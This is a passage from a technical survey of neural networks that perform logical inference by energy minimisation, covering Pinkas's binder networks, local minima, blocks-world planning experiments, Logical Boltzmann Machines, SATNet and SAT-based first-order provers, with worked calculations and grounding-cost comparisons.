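The user can ask an incomplete question. Besold and colleagues point out that clamping only "Anne" and "mother" makes the network settle on one of several inferences about them, such as that Anne's mother is her parent or that Anne has a grandparent. The likelihood of each inference depends on the penalties and on the inference's length. Clamping the rules that a proof should use can also help the network find the proof sooner.

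### Two earlier designs

The idea of finding proofs by minimising energy predates 1991. Ballard's *Parallel Logical Inference and Energy Minimization* (1986) built it into a network with one unit for each clause, each possible match between an atom and a negated atom, and each possible variable value. Inhibitory connections keep the units for incompatible values, such as x = Anne and x = Bob, from being active together.

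Ballard's network works in two phases. In the filtering phase, it switches on as much of the clause structure as it can with consistent variable values. In the second phase, the thresholds change so that switching off clauses consisting of a single atom or negated atom lowers the energy, which can cause other units to switch off. If everything switches off, the clauses contradict each other and the refutation is complete. The network can't complete a refutation if the active clauses form a loop, because a loop has lower energy when it is on.

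This design uses at most N_v(N_v + N_c) units for variable values, given N_v variables and N_c constants, instead of grounding every rule. For the four variables in the two family rules and 1,000 people, that is 4,016 units, compared with a billion ground copies of the grandparent rule. The count stays this low only if a proof uses each clause no more than once, since x can't be both Anne and Bob. If a proof needs a clause twice, the designer has to add copies with the constants filled in, which Ballard acknowledged was not elegant. A clause with v variables may need c^v copies for c constants, which is full grounding again. The grandparent proof uses rule 1 twice, and it also needs a function, which Ballard's detailed design left out.

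Ballard thought such limits might be acceptable in a model of human thought. Ballard conjectured that a parallel machine can efficiently make any inference that people make in a few hundred milliseconds, on the assumption that these quick inferences may be restricted cases of a more general mechanism. Ballard's paper reports no simulations. Pinkas removed the single-use restriction, allowed nested functions and contradictory knowledge, and needed only one phase. Users could also clamp a new query while Pinkas's network was running, whereas Ballard's network had the negated query wired in.

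The pool of binders has another predecessor, which Pinkas credited. *Connectionist Variable-Binding By Optimization* (Anandan, Letovsky and Mjolsness, 1989) describes Frameville, a network that reasons with frames, which are templates with slots. The frame that defines revenge has slots for an aggressor, an avenger and two events in which one person thwarts another's goal. The aggressor does the thwarting in one event and is the victim in the other.

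Frameville has a pool of blank frame instances. One array links each instance to its type, and another records which instance fills which slot of which other instance, much like the later symbol and nesting matrices. The type definitions stay fixed, while the optimisation creates and connects instances. A constraint must make two slots hold the same instance to ensure, for example, that the aggressor of a revenge is also the thwarter in the first event. Anandan and colleagues described unification as matching two graphs that contain variables, with an energy that measures the mismatch.

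Anandan and colleagues also noticed that such a network can keep creating instances until the pool is empty, because a revenge needs two events and each event needs its own participants. They added a parsimony term that penalizes every new instance. The network then tends to reuse existing instances, so it may put John in the aggressor's slot because John is already there. They called such inferences plausible but not necessary. These inferences can help interpret a story or a picture, but they are not proofs. Pinkas's network adds the clause rows and the resolution conditions so that it can build new instances and record why the result follows. The 1989 paper contained no simulations of the extended system either.

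### Getting stuck

A network that lowers its energy step by step can stop at a local minimum, a state that no change to a single unit improves, although a better state exists. Pinkas and Dechter, in *Improving Connectionist Energy Minimization* (1995), give an example with five units:

E = 50AB − 200BC − 100AC − 3AD − 3AE − 3DE + 0.1(A + B + C) + 4(D + E)

With all the units off, the energy is 0, and switching on any one unit raises it. Switching on B and C together would lower it to −199.8, but a network that changes one unit at a time never reaches that state. Another local minimum has A, B and C on, with energy −249.7. From there, switching on D or E alone would raise the energy by 1, but switching on both would lower it to the true minimum of −250.7.

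The proof network has the same problem in the state that stands for "no proof", where the user has clamped the query and everything else is off. Switching on the in-proof unit of row 1 gains 1 but adds a penalty of 10, because the row has no justification yet. Raising the bias above the penalty wouldn't help, because the network would then report invalid proofs when no valid ones existed. So the network has to put most of a proof together before it gains anything, or pass through states that violate some conditions. A finished proof is easy to check, but a network that settles on "no proof" may be stuck there even though a proof exists.

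A Boltzmann machine can escape a local minimum because its units sometimes switch at random to a state with higher energy. If switching on a unit would raise the energy by 9, the machine does it in about one of 8,000 updates at temperature 1, and in 29% of updates at temperature 10. But at temperature 10, a unit whose correct setting lowers the energy by 10 is still wrong 27% of the time, so the network would keep destroying its proofs. The usual compromise is simulated annealing, which starts at a high temperature and lowers it slowly. If the cooling is slow enough, the network reaches the global minimum in the limit. Pinkas and Dechter note that such a schedule is hard to find, so in practice these networks have no guarantee of success even in exponential time.

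Pinkas's (1993) doctoral thesis, *Logical Interference in Symmetric Connectionist Networks*, reports that the method, when run in parallel, did better than other existing algorithms on large, randomly generated satisfiability problems. These problems were propositional, so the result doesn't show how often the network finds first-order proofs.

Pinkas and Dechter also found that a better rule for updating the units can remove the problem if the connections form a tree, meaning that they contain no closed loop. Each unit then passes two numbers towards the root: the best result its branch can achieve if the next unit is on, and the best if it is off. The root chooses its value, and the choices pass back along the branches. This finds the global minimum in time proportional to the size of the network.

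With loops, no such guarantee is possible for deterministic units that all follow the same rule and may start in any state. The proof uses a ring of six units whose only global minima are 010101 and 101010. Suppose all six units start in the same state and update in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, over and over. Units 1 and 4 sit opposite each other and always receive the same inputs, so they always take the same value. The same is true of units 2 and 5, and of units 3 and 6. But in both global minima, opposite units have different values, so the ring never reaches either one.

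Besold and colleagues conclude that first-order networks, which have many loops, must be incomplete even when proof length is limited. This conclusion is broader than the theorem, which covers only deterministic units. In a Boltzmann machine, units 1 and 4 can randomly take different states, which breaks the symmetry. The obstacle for Boltzmann machines is the time they take to escape local minima.

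Loops are unavoidable in the proof network. For example, the three units that mark a row as original, copied or resolved inhibit one another, which forms a triangle. Pinkas and Dechter considered fixing the values of some units so that the rest form a tree, solving the tree, and repeating this for every combination of fixed values. In the grandparent network, which builds a five-line proof, each binder has four competing symbol units, and at least two of them must be fixed to break all the loops. Each of the 12 slots has six competing fillers, and at least four must be fixed. That makes at least 60 fixed units and 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸. Skipping combinations in which two competitors are on together still leaves about 180 billion.

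## Can a network learn these constraints, and what did the experiments show?

A network that only lowers its energy often gets stuck in a state that breaks some constraint. Pinkas and Cohen tried to make this less common through practice. Their networks solve a series of problems from the same domain, and whenever a network gets stuck, a learning rule changes its weights. They aimed to solve later problems in fewer steps. Their paper dates from 2017, and a journal version, *High-order Networks that Learn to Satisfy Logic Constraints*, appeared in 2019 in College Publications' *Journal of Applied Logics*, in a special issue on neural-symbolic learning.

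### Planning with blocks

Each problem gives a starting arrangement of toy blocks and a goal arrangement, and the network has to fill in the moves between them. In one example, block 2 sits on block 4, which sits on block 5, and block 3 is beside them on the floor. The goal is a tower with 3 on 5 and 5 on 4, and 2 beside it on the floor. Four moves are enough: put 2 on the floor, put 4 on the floor, put 5 on 4, and put 3 on 5.

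The network has one unit for each statement such as "block 5 is on block 4 at time 3" or "block 5 moves at time 2". The user clamps the units that describe the start and the goal. General rules restrict the others, for example:

- If a block is on something now, it was there one step ago or has just moved.
- A block can move only if nothing is on top of it.
- Only the floor can support more than one object.

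A program copies each rule for every combination of objects and time steps, so the constraints in this experiment are ground. Breaking one of these constraints has a penalty of 1,000. Soft constraints with a penalty of 1 discourage unnecessary moves.

Pinkas and Cohen built two kinds of network. The symmetric one, called CONSyN, has on-off units and uses high-order connections instead of hidden units. Its unclamped units start at random values and then change one at a time until no change would lower the energy. If the result breaks a hard constraint, the program adjusts the weights and lets the units update again, repeating this until it has a valid plan.

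The recurrent network, CONSRNN, passes signals in one direction, from an input layer to an output layer, and its units take values between 0 and 1. If the output isn't a valid plan, the program uses backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to adjust the weights and reduce the constraint violations. It then copies the output back to the input, adding some random noise to help the network escape bad states, and tries again. The start and goal stay fixed throughout.

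### Measuring a violation

Both networks need a number that measures how badly a state breaks the constraints. For a single clause, Pinkas and Cohen multiply together each atom's distance from the value that would satisfy the clause. Take the clause "A or B or not C or not D":

| Unit | Current value | Value that satisfies the clause | Distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
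| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The violation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.3024. If any unit reaches its satisfying value, the product becomes zero, as it should, because one true part makes the whole "or" true. The total loss is the average violation over all clauses, weighted by their penalties. For on-off units, each product equals the energy term from the previous section, so the symmetric network can use the same function to search and to learn.

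The slope of the loss shows which way to adjust a unit. For A it is −(1 − B)CD, or −0.336 here, so raising A reduces the violation. (The paper's expanded version has the wrong sign, which would push A the wrong way.)

The experiments also used a second loss, which depends only on the literal closest to satisfying the clause. Here that is "not C", whose degree of truth is 0.4, so the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Learning then adjusts C and leaves the other three units unchanged.

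### Raising the energy of a wrong answer

Let V be the violation of a clause and β the clause's current penalty in the network. The energy is the sum of β × V over all clauses. With on-off units, V is 1 if the state breaks the clause and 0 otherwise. Adding δ to one clause's penalty therefore adds δ to the energy of every state that breaks the clause and leaves the energy of all other states unchanged.

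Pinkas and Cohen derive this change from the loss. A unit's input is minus the slope of the energy with respect to that unit, so increasing β changes the input by minus the slope of V. Working backwards from the loss through the unit's value to β gives:

change in β = λ × α × the sum over units of (slope of V)² × (slope of the unit's response)

Here λ is the learning rate and α is the clause's fixed penalty in the loss. A square can't be negative, and a unit's response never falls as its input rises, so β can only go up.

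The derivation is loose. It ignores the effect of β on other clauses, which could go in either direction. It also assumes a smooth response, but an on-off unit has zero slope everywhere except at its threshold. The derivation therefore justifies the direction of the change but not its size, which the program sets separately as the smallest change that makes at least one unit in the clause switch.

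A penalty isn't stored in one place in the network, because a clause contributes to several connections. Take "A or B or not C" from the previous section, which fails when only C is on and has the energy term C − AC − BC + ABC. Adding δ to its penalty changes four weights:

| Connection | Units that are off when the clause fails | Change in weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bias of C | 0 | −δ |
| A–C | 1 | +δ |
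| B–C | 1 | +δ |
| A–B–C | 2 | −δ |

The weight falls if the number of "off" units is even and rises if it is odd. In the failing state, only the bias of C affects the energy, which rises by δ. If A is also on, the A–C connection cancels that increase. If all three units are on, the four changes add up to δ − δ − δ + δ = 0. The rule raises the energy of only the failing state.

For an ordinary pairwise connection, this means weakening the connection when its two units are both on or both off. Hebbian learning strengthens connections in those cases, so Pinkas and Cohen call their rule anti-Hebbian. The change to each connection depends only on the states of its own units, but the program still has to find a violated clause and select the connections that belong to it.

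The rule can free a stuck network. Suppose C is clamped on, A and B are off, and the broken clause has penalty 1. Switching on either A or B would satisfy the clause but break two other constraints, each with penalty 1. The energy would rise from 1 to 2, so the network stays where it is. Once learning has raised the clause's penalty to just over 2, A or B switches on, and the network may then repair the two constraints this breaks.

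A state that satisfies every constraint remains a global minimum whatever positive penalties the clauses have. This guarantee doesn't cover blocks-world plans, because a useful plan always breaks some of the soft constraints against moving. If learning raised a soft penalty far enough, an invalid plan could have lower energy than a valid one. The program would still reject the invalid plan, because it checks the hard constraints separately.

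### What practice achieved

The constraints allowed up to six blocks and plans of up to seven steps, which produced 385 variables and 5,832 clauses. Pinkas and Cohen generated 450 random problems, 150 each with three, four and five blocks. They used 100 problems of each size for training and 50 for testing. They tested the network before training and after every ten training problems, and repeated each experiment ten times with the training problems in a different order.

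The network also learns while it solves a test problem, but the program discards those changes before the next one. The results therefore compare a network that has practised with one that learns from scratch on each problem, rather than with one that doesn't learn at all.

On three-block problems, the symmetric network at first needed an average of about 1,400 unit changes, or flips, to find a plan. It needed 385 after 10 training problems and about 250 after 20. On five-block problems, the number of rounds of updating and learning fell from about 170 to about 50 after 20 training problems. These networks started with weights compiled from the constraints. Networks that started with random weights were extremely slow at first but almost caught up after a few training problems.

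Training on easier problems also helped with harder ones. Five-block problems were the best training for five-block tests, but four-block problems helped too, and three-block problems helped somewhat less. A network trained on 20 three-block problems and then on four-block problems was, after about 60 problems in all, as fast as one trained on five-block problems. This makes sense, because the problems all have the same rules and differ only in their start and goal.

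But that network then slowed down as its four-block training continued, and lost the advantage of having started with easy problems. Similarly, the recurrent network, when trained on four blocks and tested on five, sped up after ten problems and then got worse, recovering in only some of the experiments. Pinkas and Cohen suspect overfitting, meaning the weights adapted too closely to the training problems, and think the high-order connections may be part of the cause.

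The recurrent network was also sensitive to noise in its learning rule. With a set probability, the program skipped the usual calculation for a violated clause and instead corrected one randomly chosen unit. On three-block problems, practice didn't help when this probability was below 0.12, and at 0.07 practice made the network slower. The best results came between 0.16 and 0.18. At 0.23 the network still improved with practice but was worse overall. Yet the paper lists a probability of 0.06 for its main three-block experiments, in which the network did improve. One of the figures may be a misprint, or the effect of noise may depend on other settings. The two loss functions gave similar gains, though the product did slightly better.

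All these measurements are of speed. The symmetric network accepted plans that broke up to 100 soft constraints, a very generous limit. Six objects over eight points in time can make at most 48 moves and rest on something at most 48 times. If the soft constraints were only the two kinds that Pinkas and Cohen describe, against moving and against resting on things, a valid plan could break at most 96 of them. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether practice leads to shorter plans.

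### What the network was given and what it learned

Pinkas and Cohen themselves built the rules for how blocks behave into the loss, and also used them to decide which high-order connections the network should have. Even the networks with random weights received those connections. Practice changed how strongly the weights enforced each constraint, so in effect the network learned a search strategy for problems whose rules it already had.

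An earlier report, *Representing and Learning Propositional Logic in Symmetric Connectionist Networks* (Pinkas, 1993), addresses a different task, learning the rules themselves. It gives an algorithm for learning an unknown formula from truth assignments that satisfy it. If the examples show A and B both on, both off, or B on alone, but never A on alone, a learner can infer "not A or B". This method learns rules from examples of correct answers, unlike the planning network, which is given the rules and needs no solved problems.

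Pinkas and Cohen suggest an arrangement between the two, in which a teacher points to the units that violate a constraint without writing the constraint down. They didn't test it.

The experiments also left much of the binder design untested, including binary codes and the allocation of binders from a pool. The network planned moves for a bounded number of blocks and did not unify nested terms or construct general first-order proofs. A title search found no replication with binders by another group, though one may exist under a different title.

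They also did not claim to match conventional SAT solvers, programs that look for truth assignments satisfying a set of clauses. They thought their networks might become competitive with suitable hardware and enough practice. The paper includes no direct comparison, and a problem with 385 variables is small by the field's standards. The best solvers for MaxSAT, the related task of satisfying as many clauses as possible, handle millions of variables and clauses, according to *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025).

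The two networks resemble WalkSAT, a conventional solver that repeatedly picks a violated clause and changes one of its variables. For Pinkas and Cohen, the difference was that their networks learned from one problem to the next, which no SAT solver they knew of did in 2017. Since then, researchers have trained models to guide conventional solvers. *SAT-ACT* (2026), for example, learns which variable a solver should try next. This is a safer use of learning because a bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the solver accept a wrong answer.

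### Logical Boltzmann Machines

Later work on logic as energy mostly dropped the binders and concentrated on propositions. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning and Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2023) showed how to represent any propositional formula in a restricted Boltzmann machine, without high-order connections. These machines have a visible layer and a hidden layer, with connections only between the two, which makes them simpler to train than the networks Pinkas used.

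The method rewrites a clause as a list of alternatives of which at most one can be true. "A or B or not C" becomes:

1. A
2. B and not A
3. not A and not B and not C

Each alternative has a hidden unit. The inputs to the three units are A − 0.5, B − A − 0.5, and 0.5 − A − B − C. If the clause holds, exactly one input is +0.5, that unit switches on, and the energy is −0.5. If the clause fails, all three inputs are −0.5, so the units stay off and the energy is 0. A clause with n atoms needs at most n hidden units. Formulas that aren't in clause form can take a lot of computation to convert.

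In one test, Tran and d'Avila Garcez used formulas in which 20 variables must all be true, along with at least one of ten others. Such a formula has about a billion truth assignments, of which 1,023 satisfy it. The machine found all of them after about 7.5 million random samples, in 68 seconds, and accepted no wrong ones. A person can read the solutions directly from the formula, which makes the result less impressive.

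Random SAT problems are a harder test, and with general-purpose optimisation methods the machine solved those of up to about 200 variables, which Tran and d'Avila Garcez call "much inferior to symbolic SAT solvers". In 2025, Tran and colleagues put the limit at 100 variables. Gibbs sampling, in which the two layers take turns to update at random, found solutions only below 40 variables, and gradient descent tended to get stuck above 20. Local minima are therefore still the main obstacle, even though the network is much simpler.

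Tran and colleagues also compared the machine with Loandra, a leading MaxSAT solver, on six problems of 1,260 clauses each. With five minutes per problem, Loandra satisfied 1,089 clauses on average and the machine about 1,079, though the machine did better than Loandra on one problem. Random guessing would satisfy about 945, since each clause has two atoms. *Solving MaxSAT with Matrix Multiplication* (2023) also uses restricted Boltzmann machines, and runs the random updates on chips designed for neural networks, which might help this approach compete.

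Learning from data went better. The machine started with some built-in rules, which training could revise. It was more accurate than Aleph, CILP++ and a restricted Boltzmann machine without rules on five of seven data sets. But its lead over the machine without rules was less than one percentage point on three of those five and at most 3.3 points on the other two, so the built-in rules seem to have helped only a little on most of these tasks.

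Tran and d'Avila Garcez then applied the machine to a first-order rule about images. For example, if one object is a screen and another is a television, the first is part of the second exactly when screens are parts of televisions. Separate neural networks estimate the truth of each atom for a particular pair of objects, and the Boltzmann machine receives only the resulting four propositions. The variables stay outside the machine, so it does not bind them. It scored 0.645 at recognising which objects were parts of others, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logic Tensor Networks scored 0.598 and the best other system 0.644, but neither had been given this rule.

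### Learning the rules of Sudoku

SATNet (2019) learns constraints from solved puzzles. It uses a matrix of numbers as a set of soft clauses. Given a partly filled Sudoku, it searches for values for the empty cells that violate these clauses as little as possible. To make this search differentiable, it replaces each true/false variable with a vector. Training changes the matrix until the network's answers match the solutions, so nobody has to program in the rule that a digit may appear only once in a row.

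*Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) reports that SATNet, trained on 9,000 puzzles, solved between 95.1% and 99.8% of puzzles with an average of about 36 digits filled in. On hard puzzles with as few as 17 digits, it solved about 86%. It learned something close to the rules but did not apply them reliably.

SATNet also appeared to solve Sudokus presented as images of handwritten digits. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023) found that the training program leaked the digits' correct labels. Without the labels, accuracy fell to 0%. The result for ordinary Sudoku still stands, since the puzzle's digits are meant to be part of that input. Another network, described in *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023), solved 93.5% of whole boards on the same image data set without those labels.

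In 2023, *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* showed how to make the approximate rules in SATNet's matrix explicit by converting the matrix into weighted clauses for an exact solver. This gave reliable results on 4 × 4 grids. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* recovered the exact rules of full-sized Sudoku and solved 100% of its test puzzles. Because anyone can inspect the rules and an exact solver applies them, this result extends to every Sudoku, which test accuracy alone could not guarantee.

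These systems learn their constraints, whereas the planning network was given them. But Sudoku always has 81 cells and nine digits, so the learned constraints are about fixed propositions. These results don't show that a network can learn a rule with variables and apply it through binders to new objects.

### Training with supplied rules

The other half of Pinkas and Cohen's approach, a loss built from known rules, has become common. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) translates logical constraints into a loss for ordinary neural networks, and can also search for inputs that meet a given set of constraints. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) surveys many related methods. The simplest rules it covers concern labels, such as "sharks are fish" and "sharks are not trout". Some systems enforce these rules in a final layer, for instance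 by making the score for "fish" at least as high as the score for "shark". Pinkas and Cohen had suggested combining the violation loss with an ordinary classification loss but had not tried it.

*Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search* (2025) connects such training with WalkSAT's kind of search. In Gödel logic, an "or" is as true as its truest part, so a gradient changes only one atom of a clause at a time. Pinkas and Cohen's second loss has the same property. The method worked as an alternative to other fuzzy logics, but two families of SAT benchmarks remained difficult, and the paper suggests that very large problems may need more advanced search.

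A more exact approach computes the probability that all the constraints hold. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) uses the rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. If a network gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "green" 0.7, and the two are treated as independent, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. For a single clause, this probability is one minus the product that Pinkas and Cohen used.

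The methods differ when clauses share variables. For example, if A, B and C are each independently true with probability 0.5, the clauses "not A or C" and "B or C" each fail with probability 0.25, so the average violation is 0.25. But the probability that both clauses hold is 0.625. Both hold whenever C is true, which contributes 0.5. When C is false, they hold only if A is false and B is true, which adds 0.125.

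Calculating this probability requires adding up the probabilities of all the satisfying assignments, which is impractical for many large formulas. A program can save time by counting only some of them, but that can mislead the training. In the example, counting only the cases where C is on gives 0.5, which is a fairly good estimate. But under this estimate, changing B's probability makes no difference, when in fact raising it would help. On larger formulas, such errors can reverse the direction of learning.

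LUBAC, a method that Lucile Dierckx, Alexandre Dubray and Siegfried Nijssen presented in 2025, also tracks assignments that the search has ruled out. This gives both an upper and a lower bound on the probability, which together limit the error in the direction of learning. In experiments on learning the parameters of Bayesian networks, using both bounds gave steadier results than using only one, with almost no extra computation. The bounds can still be loose for complex formulas, and the researchers have yet to test the method in complete systems that combine neural networks with logic.

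## Do binders really avoid grounding?

In their planning experiments, Pinkas and Cohen copied each rule for every combination of blocks and time steps. Yet they describe binders as "un-grounded pointing objects", which keep the structure of first-order logic "without including all grounded terms as propositions". This description is compatible with the experiments because a binder network never lists the ground terms of the language. But a program still grounds the rules that govern the binders, and the resulting network contains nothing first-order.

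### Ground rules about binders

Pinkas wrote the conditions for a valid proof with "for all" in front of them. One condition covers every pair of rows and every binder: if one row copies another, any positive atom in the row below is also a positive atom in the copy. The network has units only for particular rows and particular binders, so it needs each case separately. One of them is:

If row 1 copies row 4, and b6 is positive in row 4, then b6 is positive in row 1.

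That sentence has no variables. With five rows, six binders and a matching condition for negated atoms, there are 5 × 5 × 6 × 2 = 300 such sentences. "There exists" also disappears, because the requirement that some binder carries GrandParent becomes "b1 carries it, or b2 carries it", and so on up to b6.

The finished network is therefore as propositional as the systems that use full grounding, but it replaces variables with places in a proof of limited size instead of with the names of objects. One of its units might stand for the statement that b3 carries "mother", or that row 3 contains b5, whereas a unit in a fully ground network might stand for the statement that Bob is a parent of Anne.

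The occurs check's condition on chains of nested binders has exactly the same form as the rule that friends of friends are friends. It covers 20 binders instead of 1,000 people, so it has 8,000 ground copies instead of a billion.

### When the exchange pays

Suppose 1,000 people stand in line from tallest to shortest. The knowledge base has 999 facts, each stating that one person is taller than the next, and one rule: if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z. That makes 1,000 items. Fully grounding the rule takes a billion clauses. With N = 20 binders and K = 1,000 items, the published estimate of N²·K gives 400,000 constraints.

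But the number of binders depends on the proof. To compare two people m places apart, the network needs m + 1 binders for the people, m for the recorded facts and m − 1 for the conclusions, or 3m in all.

| Places apart | Binders | Lines of proof | Constraints, N²·K | Ground copies of the rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 36,000 | 1 billion |
| 6 | 18 | 21 | 324,000 | 1 billion |
| 50 | 150 | 197 | 22.5 million | 1 billion |
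| 334 | 1,002 | 1,333 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 999 | 2,997 | 3,993 | 9 billion | 1 billion |

The saving is enormous for short proofs and gone by the time a proof crosses a third of the line.

These figures ignore constant factors, and the estimate may be too low. Rule 1 of the family example, "everyone's mother is a parent of theirs", requires the same binder to fill two places, one of them inside the "mother" term. Written directly, that condition involves three binders, so a pool of 20 binders needs up to 8,000 copies of it rather than the estimated 400. If all 1,000 items were like this, the total would be 8 million copies, still less than 1% of a billion.

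Full grounding is a weak baseline, though. A selective grounder that works backwards from the query, and keeps only copies with at least one recorded condition, needs 25 copies of the height rule for a query about two people six places apart, and 996,004 for one about the two ends of the line. Both counts are far lower than the binder network's number of constraints. But the network can reuse its constraints for every query that fits within its bounds, while the grounder starts again each time.

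Most of the binder network's size is in its weights, which grow in proportion to the knowledge base even when binary codes keep working memory small. If the knowledge base grows from 1,000 items to a million, the estimate for 20 binders rises to 400 million constraints. A conventional prover's memory for rules also grows linearly, but the prover stores each rule once, while a network with N binders stores about N² copies.

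Pinkas and Cohen write that new long-term knowledge changes only the weights of their networks, not the structure. In their experiments, however, they derived the high-order connections from the constraints, so a new rule could also require new connections.

Functions are the best case for binders. A language with the constants 0 and 1 and the function "plus" has 2,090,918 ground terms up to depth 4. None of these terms has more than 13 different parts, so 13 binders can hold any one of them. The binders need 39 units for symbols and 338 for slots, or 377 in total. The binder network doesn't list any of the ground terms, whereas full grounding would have to list them all before it began.

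Questions about every object are much worse when no general rule settles them. "Everyone has a grandparent" follows from the two general family rules, so the person can stay a blank binder. But no general rule settles whether all 1,000 employees of a company have parking permits, so a proof has to use 1,000 separate facts. That proof needs at least 2,000 binders, one for each employee and one for each permit fact, and about 4 billion constraints by the same estimate. A ground network can store the answer in 1,000 units.

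Probabilities are a poor fit for a different reason. One proof shows that a statement follows, but the statement's probability may depend on many proofs. Suppose there are two independent ways to prove that Carol is Anne's grandparent, each with a 60% chance of being sound, and no other evidence. The probability that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, but a network that stops at one proof gets only 0.6. Markov logic networks give the correct kind of answer because they weigh every possible world, but this requires a ground copy for every case. They also have difficulty with endless terms. The standard version covers only finite domains, so *Markov Logic in Infinite Domains* (2012) had to extend it.

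### One binder for every block

The planning experiments could not have shown any of this saving, because each block had its own binder. Copying a rule for every binder was therefore the same as copying it for every object. For example, one rule requires every object that moves to end up on something. With six blocks and seven steps, it becomes 42 clauses whether it is copied for each binder or for each block.

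The same design would scale badly. Under another rule, if two objects rest on a third, the third is the floor. This rule needs a copy for every combination of three objects and a time, which would be about 7 billion copies with 1,000 blocks and seven steps.

Pinkas and Cohen expected that a pool could have far fewer binders than the domain has objects, but acknowledged that their planning examples did not directly demonstrate dynamic allocation. A fair test might use a warehouse of 1,000 blocks and a plan that moves only five of them. This test would be hard to pass because a block can move only if nothing is on top of it, and five binders aren't enough to establish that none of the other 995 blocks is there. Long-term memory would have to store the fact that the block is clear, or the network would have to check the whole warehouse.

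### What a bound costs

A network with 20 binders can prove that the first person in the line is taller than the seventh, but not that the first is taller than the eighth, because that proof takes 21 binders. The second claim is also true and follows by the same reasoning, yet the network settles into the "no proof" state, as it would if the claim were false.

If the network settles without finding a proof, the user learns very little, partly because the network may be stuck in a local minimum. Pinkas accepted this risk as a tradeoff, since a longer run makes a correct answer more likely. A positive answer is much more useful, because anyone can check the proof line by line.

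One remedy is to raise the bound and try again. Like grounding level by level, this eventually reaches a proof if one exists but may never end if none does. No procedure can do better, because first-order validity is only semi-decidable. An ordinary theorem prover can keep searching until it runs out of memory or time, but with a fixed network, someone must build a larger one for each new bound.

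Pinkas and Cohen claim to handle only bounded first-order logic, because a finite set of units has to hold the whole solution. Some earlier networks produce answers quickly by spreading activation along fixed links, but they handle only part of first-order logic. Pinkas and Cohen say that binders can express more but need a longer search, which practice is supposed to shorten.

This is a good reply to the objection that the networks can't handle proofs of unlimited length, but it doesn't justify calling the whole network "un-grounded". Binders avoid grounding over the objects in the domain by grounding over the places in a bounded proof. That is a real advantage when the domain is large and the proof is small, and describing binders this way would have been more accurate.

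### SAT solvers that search for proofs

Conventional programs can make the same exchange. When a theorem prover uses a SAT solver, it usually gives the solver ground clauses and looks for a contradiction. *Encoding First Order Proofs in SAT* (Deshane, Hu and colleagues, 2007) instead uses a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a certain kind of proof exists, so the satisfying assignment is the proof, as in a binder network. Each variable has a single value throughout such a proof, so if the proof needs a rule for two different people, the program has to supply two copies of the rule, much as the binder network fetches rule 1 twice.

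*Finding Connections via Satisfiability Solving* (Eisenhofer, Rawson and Kovács, 2026) describes a more recent prover, UPCoP. Its SAT solver chooses copies of clauses and pairs up the atoms that should cancel, while a separate unification algorithm checks that the pairs are compatible. The grandparent proof needs four clauses: rule 2, rule 1 twice, and the denial of the query. If the solver may use up to four copies of each, it has 12 choices of clause and 48 possible pairs, or 60 variables. The binder network for the same proof had 241 units. Much of the difference comes from the terms, which need units in the network but no variables in the SAT formula. Because the unification algorithm handles the terms, their depth also has no fixed limit.

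When the SAT solver finds no proof, it also reports which limits on the number of clause copies contributed to the failure, and UPCoP raises some of those limits. If none contributed, no proof exists at any size. Provability is still only semi-decidable, so when no proof exists, UPCoP may keep raising limits forever. It could also miss a proof that does exist if it raised the wrong limits. Suppose the clauses state that 0 is a number, that the successor of any number is a number, and, as the denial of a query, that nothing is a number. The first and last contradict each other, but a program could keep copying the successor rule and never try the denial. UPCoP therefore has to eventually add another copy of every clause that keeps appearing in the reports.

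Eisenhofer and colleagues tested UPCoP on 6,468 provable problems from TPTP, a standard collection, with 30 seconds for each. The best version solved 1,272, and six versions together solved 1,601. The prover meanCoP, which breaks goals into subgoals and backtracks when it gets stuck, solved 1,972. UPCoP solved 179 problems that meanCoP did not, partly because it sometimes found smaller proofs. Still, encoding a whole proof search as propositions was slower overall than searching directly, even with a modern SAT solver. This is a discouraging sign for a network that has to do the same job by lowering its energy.

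Symmetry also enlarges the search for both binders and clause copies. If a proof attempt fails with one copy of a clause, the solver may repeat it with another copy and fail in the same way. UPCoP allows the second copy only when the first is in use. The same rule for 20 binders would cut the 116,280 placements of GrandParent(mother(mother(Anne)), Anne) to 24. But the network tolerates faults because it can use binders in any order, and under this rule a single dead binder at the front of the queue would block all the others.

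### A compromise from planning

Research on automated planning offers a closer comparison with the blocks world. LiSAT, a planner Daniel Höller and Gregor Behnke presented in 2022, doesn't list every possible action. At each step it has variables for the type of action, such as "drive", and for the object that fills each slot, such as the vehicle or the destination. These slots work much like binders. To check a plan, LiSAT links each condition of an action to an earlier step that made it true, so its formula grows with the square of the plan's length. *Lifted Sequential Planning with Lazy Constraint Generation Solvers* (2023) describes encodings based on such links as an approach few planning researchers have pursued.

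Filipe and Behnke (2026), in *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, kept the actions general but partly ground the facts about the world. For instance, a package can be in only one place, so their formula stores its current place instead of a separate true/false fact for every place. The formula then grows in direct proportion to the plan's length. They tested it on 882 problems that are hard to ground, and asked for the shortest possible plan:

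| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---:|
| General actions, all facts ground | 298 |
| LiSAT | 427 |
| Partly ground facts, one variable per object | 439 |
| Partly ground facts, binary codes | 463 |

When any valid plan was acceptable, LiSAT solved slightly more problems than the binary version (606 against 593). The best choice therefore depends on the task and may be a mixture of the two approaches.

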